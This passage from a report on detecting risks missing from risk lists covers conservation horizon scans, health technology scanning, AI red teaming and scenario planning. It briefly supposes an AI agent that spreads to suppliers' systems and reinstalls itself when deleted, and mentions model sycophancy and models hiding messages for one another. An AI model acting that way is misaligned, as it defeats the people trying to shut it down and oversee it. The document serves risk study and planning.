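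On the other hand, the register does include emergencies that have never happened, such as a nuclear miscalculation between other countries and a pandemic from an unknown disease. The organizations affected by the summer's incidents had all met their countries' cyber security standards, so ordinary compliance had not been enough. By October the government seemed less comfortable waiting. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced that officials were developing plans for "when AI agents cause serious harm", and that the government was considering how companies that run essential services should report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are built to handle.

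These plans will need at least one concrete scenario. Suppose an AI agent that maintains software for hospital suppliers starts copying itself to their other systems on a Friday night, and reinstalls itself whenever someone deletes it. Somebody must have the authority to disconnect the suppliers, know which hospitals would then run out of which supplies, and be able to reach the model's developer before Monday. The planners of 2019 never had to answer the equivalent questions about tracing and quarantine, because neither of their two disease scenarios raised them.

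## The annual conservation horizon scan and its ten-year reviews

British planners had prepared for two kinds of disease, and the one that came in 2020 was neither. Horizon scanning, a structured search for early signs of issues that are not yet widely recognized, is one way to find threats missing from a list. A group of conservation scientists led by William Sutherland at Cambridge University has run a scan every year since 2009. Their scans are useful to study because the group later checked what had become of the issues it listed.

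The scan grew out of conservationists' failure to discuss the environmental costs of biofuels in advance. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a program to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. The environmental costs became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall the "haunting idea" that they could have foreseen this if they had been looking. They put the scan's budget at £9,000 a year, which presumably leaves out the participants' time.

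### From 96 suggestions to 15 issues

The scan uses a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts score a set of items privately, discuss them and then score them again. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe how a panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers did this for the latest edition. Each panelist submitted two to five issues that might affect conservation in the next 5 to 10 years, drawing on their own research and on conversations, emails and social media posts that reached an estimated 700 people. This produced 96 issues, which the organizers reduced to 88 by removing six about funding cuts, which were already happening, and merging some duplicates.

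Each panelist privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. People tire when they score a long list, so the organizers gave each panelist one of three orderings at random. They converted the scores to ranks and kept the top issues, dropping some that more than 55 percent of the panelists had already heard of. Panelists could ask to restore an issue, and they restored one, which left 35. Each panelist researched four or five issues that someone else had submitted, and in September 2025 the panel met to discuss all 35 and score them again. The 15 with the best median ranks went into the published paper.

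Asking widely clearly helped, since five of the final 15 issues came from people outside the panel. One was the plastic cable that fiber-optic drones leave behind on the battlefields of Ukraine, which can trap birds and other animals. But the search still drew more on some parts of the world than others. About two thirds of the panelists work at British institutions, and only a little over 10 percent of the people consulted were from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. In 2019 Sutherland and Ockendon also reported that it was particularly hard to find people who understood a wide range of new technologies.

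Using the median also has a drawback. When earlier panels averaged their ranks, one person with an extreme opinion could move an issue a long way. The median prevents this, even when that person is right. Suppose four panelists rank an issue 60th and the fifth, the only specialist in the subject, ranks it first. Its mean rank is 48, but its median is 60, the same as if the specialist had agreed with everyone else. She can try to persuade the others in the discussion between the two rounds, if her issue gets that far.

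Because the novelty rule excludes well-known issues, a scan can supplement a catalog but not replace it. If Britain's planners had run such a scan in 2019, a panel of disease experts would probably have rejected a coronavirus pandemic as too well known.

### The first scan after ten years

The first scan, in 2009, also listed 15 issues. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, reviewed what had happened to each.

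| Outcome after ten years | Issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Not emerged | 3 |

The five issues with widespread effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensing technology to study the environment. Changes in denitrifying bacteria, which turn nitrogen compounds in soil and water into gas, were among the issues that had not become more important. Eleven of the 15 issues, or 73 percent, had at least moderate effects. This is a good result for issues chosen because few people had heard of them, though Sutherland and Ockendon overstate it slightly when they say that "almost all" had become more important.

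The reviewers judged each issue by its development in the scientific literature and the news media. They also found that awareness of most of the issues, and involvement in them, had increased across 12 conservation organizations since 2009. Both measures reflect attention as well as harm. Microplastics have had a lot of press coverage, and an equally damaging pollutant that was harder to photograph might have scored lower. The scan may also have improved its own results, since it is meant to get researchers to write about the issues it lists.

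The reviewers were also assessing their own project, since eight of the nine had served on the panel for the 2014 edition. They reported three failures, so they were willing to criticize it, but the test would be more convincing with outside judges who did not know which issues came from the scan.

### Looking back at 2016

The panel now includes a short retrospective in each year's paper. In the 2026 edition, Sutherland and colleagues discuss six issues from the scan for 2016. If that scan had the usual 15 issues, they left out nine, so the six are not enough to calculate the scan's hit rate.

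Most of the six had grown. The use of sound recorders to detect illegal logging and hunting had developed quickly, as had satellite tracking of fishing vessels. China had expanded its environmental protection policies. More people were taking testosterone, and evidence was accumulating that even low concentrations of such hormones in water affect aquatic life.

Another issue, unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, illustrates the defense effect. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. The panel does not take credit for the agreement and acknowledges that it cannot determine whether listing an issue changed its outcome.

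The sixth issue was artificial superintelligence, which the panel listed years before the release of ChatGPT. The 2026 paper's highlights present it as having "undergone a rapid development", but the evidence in the retrospective is about more ordinary AI, such as software that identifies species in photographs and sound recordings. The panel worries that conservation funding will shift to large organizations that can do research remotely, and that local knowledge and field skills will be lost.

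This deserves credit as an early signal that conservationists should pay attention to AI. It is a weaker match for what followed. The head of a small conservation charity who read about superintelligence in 2016 would have had little reason to protect her budget for fieldwork. Sutherland and Ockendon themselves advise that the most successful issues are specific, like the spread of invasive lionfish through the Atlantic, and the 2016 entry did not follow that advice. (It may still turn out to be right about superintelligence itself.)

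### What a hit rate leaves out

Both reviews began with the issues on the list, so neither could find issues the scan had missed. If 20 obscure issues became important to conservation in the decade after 2009, and 11 of them were on the first list, the scan would have covered 55 percent of them. If there were 110 such issues, the same 11 would be 10 percent. The published result, 11 hits out of 15, would be the same in both cases.

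In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues suggested that a scan's value could also be measured by a reduction in the share of emerging issues it failed to identify. Calculating that share requires a second list of issues, made without looking at the scans. For example, somebody could ask conservation organizations which developments had forced them to change their plans since 2009, then look for each one in the scans published before it happened. Searching all of those earlier scans would be fairest, because an issue missed one year may appear the next.

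Other scans have missed major developments. Hulme (2024), in *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of methods for anticipating biological invasions, points out that an earlier scan of challenges for invasion science anticipated neither a global pandemic nor the rise of AI. It included military conflict, but not in Europe. According to Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026), in *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, the country's 2020 conservation scan listed diseases that pass from animals to people, but not a pandemic's effects on conservation work. That entry was a near miss, like Britain's influenza scenario. Like other famous failures, these examples cannot show how often scans miss something large.

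### A health scan that counted its misses

Medicine offers a better test. Health services scan for new drugs and devices to decide in advance which to evaluate and pay for. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) checked the predictions of the National Horizon Scanning Centre, then the main British system of this kind. They treated each prediction like a diagnostic test and asked experts three to five years later how much impact the technology had made.

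The centre correctly predicted the outcome for 71 percent of the technologies that had a high impact (its sensitivity) and 73 percent of those that did not (its specificity). Its predictions of high impact were right 14 percent of the time, and its predictions of no high impact were right 98 percent of the time. These percentages and their margins of error fit a sample of about 118 technologies, divided roughly as follows.

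| | High impact | No high impact |
|---|---|---|
| The centre predicted a high impact | 5 | 30 |
| The centre did not | 2 | 81 |

The centre's warnings were informative, even though its 14 percent is well below the conservation scan's 73 percent. A technology it flagged was about six times as likely to have a high impact as one it did not (5 of 35, against 2 of 83). Thirty false alarms may also be acceptable for five correct warnings if checking a technology takes few resources. The miss rate is much less certain because it rests on about seven technologies. The 95 percent confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 36 to 92 percent, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about one in twelve to nearly two in three.

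Even these two misses were probably errors of rating rather than omissions in the sense used here, because a technology appeared in the table only if the centre had made a prediction about it. A technology the centre had never noticed would not have been counted. Simpson and colleagues also warn of a possible defense effect, since the main purpose of such a system is to help control the adoption of new technologies.

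A Spanish program came closer to the data needed. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program identified 338 emerging technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those from its main sources, 31 percent had later received a full assessment, and the program had identified all of these three years before the assessment. The 31 percent is another hit rate. The miss rate would be the share of all full assessments that covered a technology the program had never identified.

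Scans for new medicines probably have an easier task than scans for new harms. *Barriers for Access to New Medicines* mentions a Swedish study that found that scanning had good sensitivity, especially for drugs that treat cancer or act on the immune system. A drug has to go through years of trials and a regulator's review before patients can get it, which leaves records for scanners to follow, while people can misuse a chatbot in a new way without registering it anywhere.

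### Invasive species

Scans for invasive species are also easy to check in one respect, because a species either arrives or does not. (Hulme objects to calling them horizon scans, since they rank particular species instead of looking for new kinds of issue.) According to *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, experts in 2013 considered 591 species that might threaten British wildlife, judged 93 to be at least a medium risk, and ranked the quagga mussel first. The mussel turned up in Britain five months after they published the list, and within two years seven of the top ten species had arrived.

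*Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* criticizes the habit of calling a scan successful when listed species are later detected, because detection does not show that anyone prevented their spread or damage. For example, experts listed the red imported fire ant as a high risk to Europe, but Hulme notes that it was already established in Sicily by the time they published their results. The listing counts as a success by this measure, even though it came too late to keep the ant out.

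In 2013, the British experts predicted the arrival of the yellow-legged hornet, which preys on pollinating insects. It went onto an alert list, with monitoring and a campaign asking the public to report sightings. According to *Horizon Scanning Brief Report* (2025), people first recorded the hornet in Britain in 2016 and have seen it every year since, but a rapid response has stopped it from becoming established. Judging predictions by whether the species became established would count the fire ant warning as a success and the hornet warning as a false alarm, although only the hornet warning is known to have helped.

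Hulme also reports that more than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of becoming established outside their native region. Experts usually draw up their lists from databases of species that are already invasive somewhere, so they would have missed all of these, however well they ranked the rest. The MIT repository has a similar limit. The species lists may have covered a larger share of the damage than of the species, since a species with a record of invasion elsewhere may be more harmful on average than one without.

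*Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (2025), a public dataset, records, for 92 of the species assessed for the British list in 2013, whether each had arrived by 2022. To find what the list missed, researchers would also need a record of the harmful species that arrived in those years but were not on it.

### The case for publishing the long list

Like OWASP's list, the conservation scan ends with a fixed number of issues. The 2009, 2014, 2020 and 2026 editions all have 15. For the 2020 edition, *A Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues for 2020*, Sutherland, Dias and colleagues started with 89 issues and discussed 38. More than 70 of the 89 didn't make the final list, about as many as in 2026.

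If the panel published these with their ranks, outsiders could tell why a later surprise was missing. The British scan for invasive species did part of this by publishing its 63 medium-risk species as an unranked long list, along with its 30 high-risk ones. When a new species arrives, anyone can see whether the experts rated it high, rated it medium, or left it off both lists. If the experts had also published the other 498 species they considered, people could distinguish a species they had dismissed from one they had never discussed.

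The long list would also provide a comparison group. The ten-year review lacked one, so the 2019 result can't show whether the panel chose better than chance. Suppose that by 2036, 11 of the 15 issues from the 2026 edition (73 percent) have had real effects, along with 50 of the roughly 70 that the panel rejected (71 percent). The panel would then have done about as well by choosing 15 issues at random. If only 14 of the rejected issues (20 percent) have had effects, the panel's choices would look much better than chance.

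The organizers would need to be able to hold back an entry, because they removed one of the issues for 2026 over ethical concerns. A list of 88 would also give them more chances to claim a success later, so reviewers should score the published issues and the rest separately. The length is not much of a problem. Descriptions in 2014 were about 200 words each, so 88 of them would take up about 18,000 words, which could go in an online appendix.

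That year also showed why somebody should check the long list itself. The organizers accidentally left four issues out of the first round of scoring. They noticed in time to add all four to the discussion, but nobody outside the panel could have caught the mistake.

### AI in the conservation scans

Three of the 15 issues for 2026 concern AI, as do two of the ten in the new South African scan. They describe harms that an AI developer might not think of. One of the three is about very small models that run on cheap sensors in remote places. Such a sensor can recognize a bird's call on the spot and send only the result, but it may not have room to store the recording, in which case nobody can check the result by listening to it later. Another is about digital twins, which are detailed computer simulations of real places or systems. The panel warns that people who rely on them too heavily may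 neglect field observations.

Seymour and colleagues raise a related problem. Models that identify species need many photographs of each one to learn it, so they could systematically fail to recognize rare species. Ecologists also have less field experience than they used to, so they are less likely to notice these errors. A planner who trusts such a model might approve a road through the last habitat of a frog that the model never learned to identify. The MIT repository's domain for failures and limitations of AI systems is broad enough to include this, but a planner who read that heading would not know to send someone to look for the frog.

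Scanners can also use AI to search, though automated scanning has a mixed record so far. Since 2017 the European Food Safety Authority has monitored more than 12,000 sources in 72 languages for mentions of over 1,000 plant pests. According to Hulme, it reported that the fire ant was established in Europe only after the news media had. The American program PREDICT spent a decade looking for new animal viruses that could infect people. It had provided no early warning when it closed, a few months before Covid-19 emerged. Such systems return many irrelevant results, and a search for the names of known pests will not find an unknown one. In the 2026 conservation scan, participants used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. The panel gave these extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15.

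Mongabay, an environmental news site, describes the aim of horizon scanning as preparedness rather than accuracy. The panel has some evidence that its scans help people prepare. Its scan for 2012 included sterile farming, which is the removal of wildlife and vegetation around crops to prevent contamination, and helped alert American regulators to the practice while they were writing food safety rules. But preparedness needs checking too, by asking who acted differently because of the scan.

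Ten years is too long to wait before reviewing an AI scan. The issues for 2026 would not be reviewed until the scan for 2036, and the pace Narayan reported for cyber tasks suggests how much AI could change by then. With the same budget, the people running an AI scan could review its list and the rejected issues every year.

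## Red teams asked to find what a list leaves out

A red team is a group assigned to challenge a plan, system or list from an opposing point of view. Unlike the conservation panel, which starts with suggestions and removes the ones people already know about, a red team can start with the finished list and try to show what is missing. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended red teams for emergency planning, but most red teams in AI do a different job. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming began in the military as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed, in AI, to a search for flaws in individual models. Such a search can find hundreds of flaws without anyone questioning the list that guides it.

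### Testing against a list and looking beyond it

Suppose a company's list names fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons. A tester assigned to fraud spends a week getting the model to write letters that could pass for a bank's. She finds forty ways to do it, all of which belong under fraud. Her colleague, who has no assigned category, spends the week using the model as customers would and noting whatever worries him. He may find nothing, but he has a much better chance than she does of finding a risk that the list leaves out.

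Most AI red teamers work more like the first tester. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), they try to cover a system's whole "harm surface" and use taxonomies of risk to organize their attacks and findings. This keeps testers from all trying the same thing, but a team that reports full coverage has covered only the risks in its taxonomy.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* draws the same distinction. One company's framework described looking for "speculative risks that may or may not be present", but only within categories such as harmful or biased outputs. The scorers gave it little credit because they wanted a process for finding new kinds of risk or new ways for a listed risk to come about. For example, a model that can take in much longer documents may learn a dangerous task from examples in the prompt, so a risk already on the list could need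 a new threat model.

In practice the two approaches overlap. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company's own staff usually choose the first areas to test. Ideally they start with a hypothesis about what the risk is, who or what poses it, and whom it would harm. Outside experts then refine or expand those areas. For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives the experts open-ended instructions. More structured testing may specify the areas, the threat models and the format of the results.

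Explorers may also need a different version of the model. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that an early version without safeguards can help them discover new risks, though some findings will be out of date once the company adds safeguards. A later version is closer to what customers will use, but testing it leaves less time to make changes.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

Companies and researchers do much of their safety testing with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and sorted them by whether people were aware of the risk and whether they understood it.

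| Type of risk | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures with established tests | Toxic text | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Failures that people expect without knowing what form they will take | New ways around a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that researchers understand but safety testers overlook | Errors on data unlike the training data | 5 |
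| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody foresaw | Agents copying one another's behavior in a group | 2 |

81 percent of the benchmarks test for known knowns, and just under 1 percent look for behavior that nobody foresaw. Yu and colleagues counted by hand and caution that their figures show trends rather than precise measurements. Reclassifying three or four benchmarks would change the smaller figure a lot but leave the overall pattern intact.

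The number is small partly because about 89 percent of the benchmarks reviewed use fixed data, and it is hard to write a fixed question about a risk nobody has thought of. Once a benchmark does reveal a new risk, everybody else knows about it too. The review covers only published benchmarks, so it can't show how much open-ended testing companies do in private.

Even so, the two exceptions show that such a search can work. In one, Perez and colleagues had language models write large numbers of test questions, and in 2022 they reported behavior they had not specifically set out to find, including sycophancy. By the time OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, some people understood sycophancy, but the launch tests did not cover it.

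The format of the tests also limits what they can find. About 68 percent of the benchmarks use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer, which would not reveal a person's growing reliance on a chatbot, however good the questions were. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers state which risks their benchmark covers and which it excludes. They count only 72 benchmarks that do something like this.

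### What open-ended testers have found

OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The clearest new finding that Ahmad and colleagues report came from tests of speech in GPT-4o, in which the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked.

Voice imitation was already a familiar risk, but in the usual threat model a fraudster clones a voice on purpose. Here the user was talking normally and the model imitated a voice by accident. A planned test of whether the model refuses to impersonate people could easily have missed this, because there was no request to refuse. OpenAI then built safeguards, along with tests to detect when the model departed from its assigned voice.

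Testers of GPT-4 discovered that it could encode and decode text, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could hide a message for another to read. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. These findings were useful but less novel, because they exposed weak safeguards in well-known areas rather than risks missing from the list.

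A company chose to publish these examples from its own program, so they can't show how often open-ended testing finds something new, or what it misses. A fairer comparison would give two groups of similar testers the same model and the same number of hours, but give only one group a list of risks. Judges who didn't know which group had written each report could then count the findings that matched no entry on the list.

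Testers did less well with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI red-teams its most capable models and also has experts spend time with each new model before release, in what its staff call "vibe checks". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the testers named it as the cause of their unease, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. After the update, OpenAI said it might also let volunteers try some models early.

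A reporting form can make a vague concern even harder to report. Ahmad and colleagues list common elements of a red teamer's report, including the prompt and answer, a category, and a risk rating. Someone who has spent an afternoon with a model and feels that it agrees with her too readily may have no single answer to paste in and no category to choose. The form should let her submit the observation anyway and leave the category blank.

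A blank category helps only if someone acts on the entries in it. After a round of red teaming, OpenAI's staff work out which examples its existing policies cover. For the rest, they have to decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. These uncovered examples are the most likely to reveal an omission, but they also take the most work, so a team in a hurry might file them under the nearest existing heading.

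Testing one model will not reveal every missing scenario, even with open-ended instructions. The hospital's booking agent could pass a month of such tests and still get stuck when it interacted with the insurer's agent. Majumdar and colleagues therefore propose two levels of red teaming, one for the model and one for the whole system over its lifetime, including the people and other software around it. They also want teams with a mix of professions. At the hospital, the second level would need someone who knows how insurers approve scans.

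### Giving a red team the list

In red-team horizon scanning, a team tests the list itself through an open-ended search for scenarios it leaves out. The team can do this before anyone has built the system in question. The procedure has four steps.

1. The organizers choose a dated edition of the list and give every member of the team a copy.
2. Each member writes scenarios that fit no entry, with a threat model for each.
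3. People outside the team check each scenario against the list and judge whether it is plausible, without knowing who wrote it.
4. Somebody records every scenario, including the rejected ones, with the reason for each decision and any disagreement among the judges.

Suppose the hospital tries this with its AI risk register. The file might contain these entries.

| Scenario | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
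| Callers learn that saying "chest pain" gets them an earlier scan, so patients with real chest pain wait longer | Add | No row covers callers who mislead the agent |
| A solar storm cuts the power and the agent goes down | Reject | The row on power cuts calls for the same response |
| The booking agent and the pharmacy's agent mix up two patients with the same name | Reject, with two of five judges opposed | The two systems are not connected |
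| The agent behaves unpredictably | Return to the writer | Nobody could act on it |

The third row shows why the file should record the judges' reason for rejecting a scenario. If the hospital connects the two systems in June, that reason no longer holds, and someone who searches the file for "not connected" will find the scenario. Without the file, someone would have to think of the mix-up again.

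Red teamers who start by studying a register for an hour may overlook whatever lies outside its categories, like the people who saw pruned fault trees. The organizers could instead have members write without the list for the first hour, then hand it out and have them cross off whatever it already covers. This would produce more duplicates but probably also more scenarios unlike the existing entries.

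The judges can cause omissions too. The editors of the list should not have the only vote, since they have a reason to decide that an old entry covers a new scenario. Judges may also find a scenario plausible mainly because they have read about something like it. One safeguard is to ask anyone who rejects a scenario as implausible to name the step that could not happen. A judge who can't name one but still thinks the scenario unlikely can give it a lower rating instead of rejecting it.

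Some scenarios should not go into a public file. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can produce information that helps people misuse a model, and a detailed account of an untried attack can do the same. The organizers can keep such entries in a restricted copy and publish only their number and general subject. Red teaming also takes a lot of money and time, though a day spent on a written list should take far less of both than weeks of testing a model.

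### Genuine and assigned dissent

A red team's members may not believe that the list is incomplete. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether sincerity matters by comparing people who really disagreed with a group to people who had been told to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low amount. In some groups a third person, B, agreed as well. In others B argued for a high amount, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

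The other people's arguments were in fact preprogrammed, and B made the same arguments whether or not B seemed to mean them. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate tended to list thoughts that supported their original view, while genuine dissent led people to consider the case more widely.

Participants who heard a devil's advocate may have been unsure what the advocate really thought. To test this explanation, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, told some participants the advocate's true opinion, which either matched the assigned position or did not. This time they also measured the number and quality of the solutions participants produced. The genuine dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one who believed the assigned position.

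In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that even a dissenter who is wrong frees others to think for themselves. If so, a red team may help a list's editors even when every scenario it proposes is unlikely.

These experiments measured how dissent affected the people who heard it, so they are better evidence about whether editors will think harder after meeting a red team than about whether the team will find good scenarios. An assigned team might find an excellent scenario that nobody takes seriously. Where possible, the organizers should recruit people who already think the list is wrong, such as the contracts manager whose card the hospital left out.

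When nobody disagrees, an organization may have to assign someone to do so. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two ways of doing this in 25 groups with a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who criticizes a plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans based on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. A red team with only an afternoon might reasonably choose dialectical inquiry.

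Permission to criticize also seems to help people produce ideas. In *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues gave 52 groups of five American women 20 minutes to suggest ways to reduce traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. They told some groups not to criticize one another's ideas, the usual rule for brainstorming. They encouraged others to debate and criticize, and gave the rest no special instructions. The debating groups produced significantly more ideas than those with no instructions. The brainstorming groups fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

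The American results cast doubt on the belief that criticism stifles ideas, though they do not show that debate beats brainstorming. After the discussion, participants privately wrote down ideas they had thought of but not mentioned, and the debaters reported more of these than the people given no instructions. Even in a group that welcomes argument, people keep ideas to themselves. A red team's organizers should collect written scenarios before the meeting, since earlier research reviewed by Nemeth and colleagues found that people working separately produce many more ideas than a group does, and again afterward to capture ideas that people held back.

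### Imagining that the harm has already happened

Another way to prompt ideas is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed for project teams. The leader announces that the project has failed badly, and each member privately writes down every reason for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have recorded them all, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. A red team could adapt the announcement: "It is 2028, and last year's worst AI accident matched nothing on our list. What happened?"

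Supporters of the premortem usually cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem* that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. The certainty of the event mattered more than whether it lay in the past or the future. Explanations of certain events were also longer and drew more on specific episodes, which should suit a team that wants scenarios instead of categories.

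People often misstate this result. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining the event had happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30 percent, and The Uncertainty Project's *Pre-Mortem* describes an increase in the ability to forecast accurately. The experiment showed neither. Someone who would have listed ten reasons might now list thirteen, and all three extra reasons could be wrong.

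Later studies come closer to testing the claim. In one that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. That helps if they were overconfident, but people can lose confidence in a plan without finding out what is wrong with it.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff is more relevant to missing risks. They randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to identify the risks of a plan, taken from a historical case, to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior faculty who did not know which technique each team had used scored every risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted those above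 70 on both as "quality" risks.

The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and were better at finding the surprises that people in the historical case had missed. The second result is the most useful because it compares the teams' ideas with real events instead of the judges' opinions. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same subject, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests. The evidence is limited to one plan and roughly twenty teams. Some engineers may have known the history of such fuses, although random assignment should have spread them across both groups.

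The premortem can also push people towards certain causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that it reduced overconfidence but led people to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more than on their own skill or effort. An AI company's staff might list hackers and careless customers but leave out their own training methods, which apparently caused the sycophantic update. The leader could ask for a second list of causes, limited to things the company did.

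### Estimating what two teams both missed

An organization can estimate how much a red team missed with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and then make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

Two red teams can do the same with scenarios if they work separately on the same list. Suppose the first team finds 20 plausible scenarios, the second finds 15, and 10 appear in both sets. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios (10 of 20). If it was equally good at finding everything else, its 15 scenarios are half of the total:

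total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different scenarios, so about 5 remain unseen.

The estimate depends heavily on how judges match the scenarios. One team may write "a cloned voice orders a payment" and the other "a fake video call from the finance director", and a judge has to decide whether these are the same scenario. If a strict judge finds only 7 matches, the estimated total rises to about 43, with about 15 unseen. A lenient judge who finds 12 matches gets a total of 25, with 2 unseen. The organizers should set the matching rule before anyone sees the results.

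A more serious problem is that some scenarios are much easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 70 scenarios, of which 10 resemble recent news stories and 60 do not. The first team finds all 10 of the familiar ones and the second finds 9. Of the 60 obscure ones, the first finds 10 and the second finds 6, with only 1 in common.

The teams again find 20 and 15 scenarios, with 10 in common, so the formula again gives a total of 30. But 45 scenarios remain unseen instead of 5. The teams overlapped because both had followed the news, while the formula assumes that this much overlap means they had found most of the scenarios.

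Calculating separately for familiar and obscure scenarios would help. In this example, it correctly gives 10 × 9 / 9 = 10 familiar scenarios and 10 × 6 / 1 = 60 obscure ones. But in practice the second figure would be very uncertain because it depends on a single match. With two matches, it would have been 30.

Choosing teams with different backgrounds reduces the shared bias but can cause the opposite error. A team of software engineers and a team of nurses may each find scenarios that the other would rarely think of. If they have only 2 scenarios in common, the formula gives a total of 150, which could be far too high. The mixed teams would still be better at finding omissions, since they would have found 33 different scenarios instead of 25.

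No version of the formula counts scenarios that neither team could have thought of. When both teams share a profession and read the same news, the hospital should treat the estimate of 5 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

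## Scenario planning and AI scenarios

Red teams usually propose many scenarios and describe each one briefly. Scenario planners write only a few, in much more detail, and test their plans against each. Writing in this detail can reveal a threat nobody has listed, because the writer has to explain how the world gets from one year to the next.

### From driving forces to stories

Planners start with the forces that could change their situation, such as new technology, prices and laws. They set aside the ones they can predict fairly well and choose the uncertain ones that matter most. In the scenario-axes technique, a standard version of the method, they choose two forces and two possible outcomes for each, and the four combinations become the outlines of four stories.

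The hospital with the AI booking agent might build four scenarios from two questions, whether insurers use agents of their own and whether the hospital still employs clerks who can book scans by hand. The hospital plans to have clerks take over if its agent fails, which works only in the two scenarios with clerks. In the scenario with insurers' agents and no clerks, the writer also has to describe how a patient gets a scan on an ordinary day. The hospital's agent and the insurer's agent arrange it, and no employee sees their messages. The writer may well then ask what happens if the agents never agree on a date.

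British officials write one reasonable worst-case scenario for each group of risks, whereas scenario planners want futures different enough to call for different plans. Scenario planners also hope to correct people's tendency to predict too little change. *Scenario Planning*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, attributes this tendency to anchoring on the present, difficulty weighing new possibilities properly, and overconfidence.

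Choosing which forces to consider can cause omissions. When the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025, it began with 25 parameters that could shape AI's future. Even if each had only two values, there would be 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. A group can write only a handful of these, so it may leave out the one that matters.

### Shell and the oil crisis

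Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s. The oil company Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s and became its most famous user. Pierre Wack, who led the work, later described how his team had prepared Shell's managers for a sudden rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. By 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenarios (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

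This is thin evidence for the method. Wack was describing his own work, and he published his account in 1985, twelve years after the crisis. Nobody knows how Shell would have responded without the scenarios, and a company whose scenarios were all useless would have had little reason to write about them. A later study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and made more profit, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to use scenarios in the first place.

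### Experiments on scenarios and judgment

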